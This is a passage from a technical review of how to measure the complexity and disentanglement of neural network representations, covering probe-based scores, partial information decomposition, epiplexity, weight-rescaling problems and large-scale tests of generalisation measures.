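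The entropy was higher because the gates switched more independently, not because they switched more often. About half of them were open on average for every dataset. During training on CIFAR-10, the total correlation of the gates, as a share of their summed entropies, fell roughly in proportion to n^(−0.24), where n is the number of epochs, so ten times as much training cut it by about 42%. Training made the layer more complex and its gates more independent at the same time, as the identity behind Ren and colleagues' result requires. This doesn't fit well with the idea that independence comes from simplicity.

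### How late can a probe read a feature?

An encrypted picture contains the same information as the original, but a network without the key can't use it. Fel, Béthune and colleagues, in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, therefore measure the information that a limited probe can extract. For a class of probes V, this V-information is

I_V(x → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z|x),

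where H_V(z) is the lowest average surprise about the feature z that a probe in V can achieve without seeing x, and H_V(z|x) is the lowest it can achieve with x. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. Fel and colleagues use linear probes, for which a formula gives the answer directly.

They then score a feature by how late in the network it becomes readable:

K(z) = 1 − (1/n) Σ_ℓ I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z),

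where f_ℓ(x) is the output of layer ℓ and n is the number of layers. (K here is not Kolmogorov complexity.) Suppose the V-information about a colour at five successive layers is 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and the V-information about whiskers is 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0. The colour has a complexity of 0.1 and the whiskers 0.7.

Rotating the activations in any of these layers doesn't change the score, because a linear probe can undo the rotation. Rotating the features can change it. Suppose that at an early layer a linear probe explains 99% of the variance in a disc's hue and none of the variance in its size. For normally distributed features, that is 3.32 bits in total. If hue and size vary equally, the probe explains only about half the variance in each of their 45-degree mixtures, or 0.49 bits each and 0.99 bits in total. The mixtures therefore have a higher average complexity. So the score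 could help separate factors that become readable at different depths, but not factors such as horizontal and vertical position, which probably become readable together. Fel and colleagues didn't use the score to choose between codes, so they didn't test this.

They applied it to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To allow for superposition, they used directions in the second-to-last layer as features instead of individual neurons. They extracted 10,000 directions, about five times the number of neurons in that layer, and scored each on 20,000 pictures.

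They grouped the directions into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them to see what simple and complex features look like. The simplest features responded to lines, blurred backgrounds, colours such as those of grass and sky, and, less obviously, watermarks. The most complex responded to insect legs and whiskers. Simple features mostly reached the end of the network through its shortcut connections, which pass a layer's output on unchanged, whereas the network built up complex ones gradually.

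Simple features also tended to appear earlier in training. The correlation between a feature's complexity and how late in training a linear probe could read it was close to 0.5. Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance by its average contribution to the network's class scores. Importance and complexity appeared unrelated after one epoch, but after 90 epochs the more complex features were generally less important.

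The average complexity of the features rose quickly in early training and then levelled off. Among the most important 1% of features, however, complexity fell over time, as these features became readable at earlier layers. This fall is the finding most favourable to the idea that training simplifies representations, but some of it may come from the complexity score becoming more accurate. The score is accurate only if every layer makes each feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this is clearly untrue early in training, when the score can overestimate complexity. They also studied only one network.

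### How powerful does the probe have to be?

Fel and colleagues keep the probe simple and vary the layer. Eastwood and colleagues instead keep the code fixed and increase the probe's capacity step by step. They add two scores, explicitness and size, to the existing scores for disentanglement (D) and completeness (C).

To calculate explicitness, they train probes of increasing capacity to predict a factor and plot the error against capacity. If A is the area between this curve and its lowest level, then

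E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)].

Here κ₁ and κ_T are the smallest and largest capacities, ℓ_b is the error of a guess that ignores the code, and ℓ* is the lowest possible error. For example, suppose capacities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give errors of 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, with ℓ_b = 1 and ℓ* = 0. The area is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and the denominator is 2, so E = 0.75. If the smallest probe does as well as any larger one, E = 1. The size score, S, is the number of factors divided by the number of units, so a code with ten units for seven factors has S = 0.7.

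The table shows results for MPI3D, the robot-arm pictures, which have seven factors. Two of the codes are artificial. One consists of the true factors with a little noise, and in the other each unit is a weighted sum that depends almost equally on every factor. D comes from neural-network probes.

| Code | D | E, neural-network probes | E, random forests | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True factors plus noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
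| True factors, linearly mixed | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.7 |
| ResNet18 trained on ImageNet | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.001 |

Whether explicitness (E) changes under rotation depends on the probe. In a test that mixed the factors more drastically than a rotation does, E stayed at 1 with a neural-network probe, because the smallest such probe is linear and can recover the mixed factors perfectly. With a random forest, E fell to 0.72. Each split in the forest's decision trees compares a single unit with a threshold, so the forest needs many splits to approximate a slanted boundary. This applies to rotations too. A limited probe can therefore favour a disentangled code if its limits depend on the axes.

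Raw pixels get a surprisingly high explicitness score (E). Eastwood and colleagues measure a neural-network probe's capacity by the parameters it has beyond those of a linear probe, and a linear probe on thousands of pixels already has many. Larger codes therefore tend to look more explicit, so E needs to be read alongside the size score. Autoencoders show the same effect, with E rising from 0.72 with ten units to 0.93 with 500. Switching from a logarithmic to a linear scale for capacity left the ranking mostly unchanged, but it changed the position of raw pixels when the probes were neural networks.

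Explicitness strongly predicted how useful a code was. Across 30 codes from autoencoders, VAEs and β-VAEs, its correlation with performance on 14 new tasks was 0.96 for linear probes and 0.88 for shallow random forests. Disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) had much weaker correlations with linear probe performance. However, the tasks favoured explicitness. Half involved computing a weighted sum of the factors and half involved deciding whether one factor was above its median, so a code with easily readable factors was bound to do well.

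Another drawback is that the method requires the true factors and a separate probe for every factor at every capacity. But it shows how a code falls short. If the smallest probe is linear, and the probes predict every factor perfectly with E = 1, the code matches the factors up to an invertible linear map. In that case, only D and C can show whether the code's units line up with the factors.

### How many neurons must one read together?

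Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, measure how widely a network spreads its information about a label. Partial information decomposition splits this information into pieces according to which neurons provide it. With two neurons, a piece may be available from either one, from only one of them, or only from both together. Let Π_α be the size of a piece in bits, m_α the smallest number of neurons that reveals it, and I the total. The representational complexity is the average

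C = (1/I) Σ_α Π_α m_α.

If the label is the exclusive-or of two neurons, all the information about it depends on reading both neurons together, so C should be 2. Ehrlich and colleagues got 1.89 for neurons with eight activity levels, where the label depends on whether each neuron is in the upper or lower half of its range. They attribute the difference to their definition of redundancy.

That definition has a large effect in small examples. For two neurons that individually give I₁ and I₂ bits, the formula becomes

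C = 2 − (I₁ + I₂ − R)/I,

where R is the redundant information. Ehrlich and colleagues define R by how much one learns from being told that at least one of the neurons has its actual value. For an exclusive-or of two on-off neurons, this leaves three of the four combinations, only one of which has the right label. The probability of the right label falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so R = −0.58 bits and C = 1.42. Now suppose the label simply copies the first neuron and the second is irrelevant. Two of the three remaining combinations have the right label, so R = 0.42 bits, and C is again 1.42, although reading one neuron is enough.

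This matters for the rotation test. If the label is a disc's size, a code with one on-off neuron for size and another for hue scores the same as a code in which size is the exclusive-or of the two neurons. With eight levels per neuron, the scores differ, at about 1.55 for the first code and 1.89 for the second. But if the label were the exclusive-or of size and hue, the ranking would reverse. As with synergy, which axes look simple depends on the label.

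Ehrlich and colleagues trained 20 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each had three layers of five neurons, with eight activity levels per neuron. C fell during training and from each of these layers to the next. In networks for CIFAR-10, C stayed level for about ten epochs and then fell to nearly 1. Some of the digit networks had to give their answer in binary, a format with a C of 1.46. The C of their hidden layers still ended up below that value.

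So trained networks make the label available from single neurons. This doesn't mean that each factor has its own neuron, because a layer with one neuron per class also has a C of 1. Reing and colleagues' alternative measure, which can handle more neurons, fell early in training but not from layer to layer, so part of the result depends on the choice of measure.

The full calculation is practical for at most five neurons, because the number of different pieces of information grows from 7,579 with five neurons to more than 7.8 million with six. For wider layers, Ehrlich and colleagues combine neurons into groups of d and treat each group as one neuron. They proved that the true C lies between the grouped score and d times that score, so even pairs leave a factor of two between the bounds. Measuring a random sample of neurons gives no such guarantee. It can miss information that needs more neurons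 than the sample contains, and it can leave out a single neuron that holds the same information as several sampled neurons together.

### Complexity for an observer with limited time

A file from a good pseudorandom number generator has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program and a short seed produce it. To anyone without the seed, it looks like pure noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines complexity for an observer who can't spend unlimited time looking for the pattern. Unlike the other measures in this section, it counts the bits in a program, but only among programs that run within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimises

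|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. The length of P* is the epiplexity, S_T, which measures structure the observer can learn. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, H_T, which measures what still looks random. Finzi and colleagues proved that pseudorandom data have nearly the maximum H_T and almost no S_T for any observer limited to polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length.

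They demonstrated the difference with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own colour and its neighbours'. A language model was trained to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15 it learned the pattern almost at once, so both the entropy and the epiplexity were low. Under rule 30 it made no progress, so the entropy was high and the epiplexity close to zero. Under rule 54 it kept improving slowly, and the epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short, so their Kolmogorov complexities barely differ.

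Entropy and epiplexity also depend on the order of the data. When Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, both were higher when the final board came before the moves than when it came after them. Inferring the moves from the final board is much harder than working out the board from the moves.

Finzi and colleagues also estimate epiplexity with a more rigorous method than prequential coding. They train a student network on data generated by a teacher network and add up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between their predictions. This gives an explicit code for the student with a known running time. The method is usually 2 to 10 times slower than ordinary training. Prequential estimates were typically several times larger but ranked datasets similarly.

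Epiplexity describes a dataset, but one could also apply it to a table of codes. An encrypted table would look random to a time-limited observer without the key, even though a short program produces it from the original, so the time limit can rule out some of the most convoluted codes. But as with Kolmogorov complexity, rotating the codes hardly changes the total, S_T + H_T, if the observer has the little extra time needed to undo the rotation.

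## Can complexity scores be compared across architectures and datasets?

If a convolutional network trained on photographs has a complexity score of 2,000 bits and a transformer trained on text has a score of 3,000, the transformer isn't necessarily more complex, because the scores also depend on the description language, the scaling of the weights, the effort put into finding a short description, and the data. Any of these can change a score by more than the differences researchers want to measure, sometimes without changing what the network computes.

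### Every architecture is its own language

The constant in the invariance theorem is roughly the length of an interpreter for one programming language written in another, and it matters most for small objects. Suppose each interpreter takes 5,000 bits. If one object's shortest program is more than 10,000 bits shorter than another's in the first language, its shortest program is also shorter in the second. If the gap is smaller, the ranking may reverse. A 45-degree rotation adds far fewer than 10,000 bits, so the choice of language can decide whether the separate or the mixed code for position and size looks simpler.

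Shaw and colleagues acknowledge the same limit on their description-length objective for transformers, whose constant becomes negligible only when the dataset is complex.

A network's architecture makes up much of the language used to describe it. A convolutional layer that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a 28 by 28 picture has nine weights. A fully connected layer can compute the same function, but it has 614,656 weights, of which 6,724 are non-zero (if the convolution pads the picture's edges with zeros). The second layer is about 750 times as complex if complexity is measured by counting non-zero weights. A better code would exploit the repetition of the same nine values and give the two layers descriptions of similar length.

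The difference in complexity scores between architectures may grow with the length of the program being represented. Shaw and colleagues derived upper bounds on the bits a transformer needs to hold a program of length |z|. If the program is stored in extra input tokens and all the layers share their weights, about |z| bits plus a small term are enough. If it is stored in the weights of the fully connected layers, the bound grows with |z|². A 1,000-bit program might therefore take about 1,000 bits in the first design and on the order of a million in the second.

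The description language also depends on what the network has already learned. Prequential coding gives a short description to whatever a network learns quickly, and a network learns more quickly if it starts with relevant knowledge. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* treats description length as relative to the learner and suggests that pretraining shortens the descriptions of complex solutions. A pretrained network's score leaves out what it learned in pretraining, so it isn't comparable with the score of a network that started from random weights.

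### The same function with different weights

Even within one architecture, many settings of the weights compute the same function. A ReLU unit's output is proportional to its input when the input is positive, so multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged. For example, a network with one input, one ReLU unit and one output could have both weights equal to 1. The next table compares this network with its rescaled version, for an input and target of 1 and a squared-error loss. For the Fisher–Rao norm, the output noise is assumed to be Gaussian with variance 1.

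| Measure | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 10 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest curvature of the loss | 4 | 200.02 |
| Largest curvature, adjusted for the size of each weight | 4 | 4 |
| Squared Fisher–Rao norm | 4 | 4 |

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used such rescalings to criticise the idea that networks generalise well because they lie in flat regions of the loss. They proved that rescaling can make practically any minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions. If flatness is instead measured by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, all minima are equally flat, because rescaling traces out an endless valley of equally good settings and so gives every minimum infinite volume. Dinh and colleagues accept that the minima that generalise well in practice tend to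 be flatter, but argue that flatness has no meaning until one specifies how the weights are parameterised.

Rescaling also affects description lengths that depend on how precisely each weight has to be stored, as in flat minimum search. Suppose one layer has 1,000 weights and the next has 100. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the acceptable error in each weight becomes ten times larger in the first layer and ten times smaller in the next. If the code length depends only on absolute precision, it falls by 900 × log₂ 10 ≈ 2,990 bits.

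One remedy is to measure changes relative to the size of the weights. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that some measures of this kind stay the same when whole layers are rescaled but not when single neurons are. Adjusting for the size of each weight separately, as in the third row of the table, solves that problem too.

The Fisher–Rao norm goes further. For ReLU networks with L hidden layers and no bias terms, *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* gives the formula

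‖θ‖² = (L + 1)² E[⟨∂ℓ/∂f, f⟩²],

where f is the network's output and ℓ is the loss. The weights appear only through the output, so any two networks with the same depth and the same function have the same norm. This is awkward for Dong and Zhou, who wanted complexity to distinguish networks that compute the same function in different ways.

Depth remains a problem because adding a second hidden layer that only copies the activations of the first raises the factor (L + 1)² from 4 to 9. The paper that introduced the norm divided it by L + 1 when comparing networks of different depths, and the result stayed nearly constant.

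The norm also depends on the data used to compute it. With squared error and Gaussian noise, its square is proportional to the average squared output. Doubling the brightness of every picture doubles the output of a ReLU network without biases, so the squared norm quadruples. The norm also depends on the choice of labels. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, it was 1.61 with labels drawn from the network's own predictions and 22.68 with the actual labels. For a network trained on random labels, the two values were 2.12 and 35.98. The second network has the higher norm under either choice of labels, but comparing 22.68 for the first with 2.12 for the second would reverse the order.

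### A high score may reflect a poor search

A practical description length is an upper bound, so a short description shows that a network is simple in the chosen language, but a long one may only mean that the search missed a shorter one. In Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment, training found a description about 3,000 times as long as that of a hand-built solution. If two architectures had received those scores, one would have looked far more complex, even though the difference came from the search.

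Comparing the bits in the networks' weights also makes sense only at the same loss, because a classifier that ignores its input has a very short description. The alternative is to add the bits needed to correct each network's errors to the bits in its weights.

Numerical precision can change which of two codes is shorter. Suppose one code has 10 units that take 8 bits each, and another has 20 units that take 3 bits each. The second code is shorter, at 60 bits to the first's 80. If every unit has to be stored eight times more finely, each takes 3 more bits, and the first code becomes shorter, at 110 bits to the second's 120. It is better to round both codes until their reconstruction errors reach the same level than to use the same number of decimal places for both, because a unit's scale is arbitrary.

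### The amount of data changes what is simplest

In a two-part code, the predictor's description has a fixed length, while the number of bits needed for the labels grows with the dataset. A crude predictor therefore gives the shortest total for a small dataset, and a more complex, accurate one gives the shortest total once it saves more bits on the labels than its longer description adds.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* applies this to shortcuts, which are features that are easy to learn but unreliable. For example, a classifier that identifies water birds by the water behind them might fail on one standing on land. The task in the experiments was to decide whether a coloured handwritten digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape fully determined the label, while its colour matched the label only 75% of the time.

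Encoding a label takes 0.81 bits given the colour and none given the shape. If the shape-based predictor takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the colour-based one, the total length of predictor and labels is shorter with shape only when there are more than about 1,230 pictures. With fewer pictures, the colour-based predictor gives better compression, even though it would fail as soon as the colours changed.

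More data can also make a network less reliable. In another version, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. They also added a column of pixels to each picture, in one of 100 patterns. The pattern and the colour together determined the label exactly, but using them required memorising the patterns. The networks relied most on shape when they had an intermediate amount of data, and switched to the patterns when they had more.

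Across many variants of the task, the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted these switches had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed sizes, although the networks changed over gradually and the theory predicts an abrupt switch. The researchers had estimated the description lengths by training the same kind of small, fully connected network whose behaviour they wanted to predict. This probably helped the predictions, but the same features might have very different description lengths for a convolutional network.

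So two networks may differ in complexity only because they had different amounts of data and learned different features. A low score also doesn't show that a network has found the true factors. In the first version, for example, the simplest solution for a small dataset relied on the colour.

### Tests on thousands of networks

Most large tests of complexity measures concern generalisation rather than disentanglement, but they still show how the measures behave when the architecture or training changes.

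Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They varied seven settings, including depth, width and weight decay, and calculated over 40 measures. They then used rank correlation to check how closely each measure's ranking of the networks matched their ranking by the gap between training and test error. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

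They calculated the correlation among networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged over the settings. This prevents one influential setting from dominating. A measure that reflected depth and was otherwise random would have a correlation of 0.36 across all the networks together, but only 0.11 by their method. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10:

| Measure | When depth varies | When weight decay varies | Average over seven settings |
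|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.909 | 0 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound (based on how much each layer can stretch its input) | −0.908 | −0.073 | −0.434 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | −0.553 | 0.551 | 0.154 |
| Path norm (based on products of weights along each route through the network) | 0.934 | 0.338 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.824 | 0.741 | 0.516 |

The Fisher–Rao norm ranked networks fairly well when weight decay varied, but tended to get the order wrong when depth varied. Deeper networks generalised better in this experiment, so the norm's depth factor may partly explain the wrong order.

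Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its loss reached about 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted the generalization gap. Even the small remaining differences in loss had an average correlation of 0.147 with the gap, almost as high as the Fisher–Rao norm's. Comparisons between networks trained to clearly different losses would be even harder to interpret.

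Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages can hide serious failures. They judged 24 measures by their worst results in 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of effect on generalisation for at least one change of setting. Most measures predicted the effect of changing the amount of training data well, but were much worse for changes in depth and width. Width usually made too little difference to test, and only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths remained after they discarded those within the noise.

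The path norm, one of the better measures in the table, was later found to be very sensitive to the training method. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 networks on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. With small training sets, the path norm was about 100,000 with one common optimiser and about 0.1 with another at the same learning rate. Cutting the second optimiser's learning rate to a tenth raised the norm to 100,000 or more, while the test error barely changed.

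Zhang and Louis also tested a measure that combines the size of the weights with their tolerance to noise. It was less sensitive to the training method, but it gave nearly identical values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. A bound based on how likely random weights are to fit the training data ranked the three datasets correctly. But that bound doesn't depend on the trained weights, so it can't compare two networks with the same architecture and training data.

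Sharpness also has limits. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found that the link between sharpness and generalisation in two-layer ReLU networks depends on the architecture and the data. In some cases, the flattest solutions provably generalise. In others, some of the flattest solutions don't generalise, but training that seeks flat solutions still finds ones that do. Flatness alone therefore can't explain why the solutions found by training generalise.

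The most encouraging recent results come from scoring sharpness and complexity separately. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted that a network with lower values of both would generalise better than one with higher values of both. With suitable measures, the prediction worked well in many settings, including some that pooled different kinds of networks, but some settings remained partly unexplained. The most robust complexity measure was the size of a network's outputs on a fixed set of reference inputs, which doesn't depend on how the weights are parameterised.

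Cheng and colleagues also distinguish between a good penalty and a good measure of complexity. Weight decay often improves a network during training, but rescaling can change the sum of squared weights arbitrarily, so that sum may be useless for comparing trained networks. Showing that a complexity penalty helps training therefore doesn't establish that its value can be compared between networks.

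*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that, in language models, the same complexity measure could correlate strongly with generalisation at two different layers, but positively at one and negatively at the other. Some models that generalised well had high scores and others had low ones. A comparison between models can therefore depend on which layer a researcher chooses.

### What a fair comparison needs

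No single adjustment deals with all these problems, but researchers can control for each one and check whether the control worked.

| Obstacle | Control | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Description language | Use one coding scheme for every network, and count any pretraining | Repeat the comparison with a second reasonable scheme |
| Scaling and depth | Measure outputs, or adjust for the size of each weight | Rescale two layers and insert a layer that copies its input; the score should not change |
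| Weak search | Give every network the same search effort and several starting points | Include a network with a known short description and see whether the method finds it |
| Unequal accuracy or precision | Compare at the same loss, and round codes to the same reconstruction error | Repeat at several error levels |
| Data | Use the same training set and the same reference inputs | Repeat with several dataset sizes |
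| Failures hidden by averages | Change one setting at a time, with several random seeds | Report the worst case as well as the average |

Some of these controls are hard to apply to very different architectures. Ren and colleagues gave their networks last layers of the same width to make the gate entropies comparable, but a convolutional network and a transformer may have no matching layers. Dividing each score by that of a random network of the same size corrects for size, but not for differences in which functions each architecture can represent easily.

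Within a single architecture, a researcher can test whether disentangled codes are simpler by rotating a trained autoencoder's code and adding the reverse rotation to its decoder. The function, the data and the reconstruction error stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the arrangement of the code or the weights that process it. Repeating the test in several architectures would show whether the same kind of code, disentangled or rotated, scores as simpler in each, even if a bit in one isn't equivalent to a bit in another.
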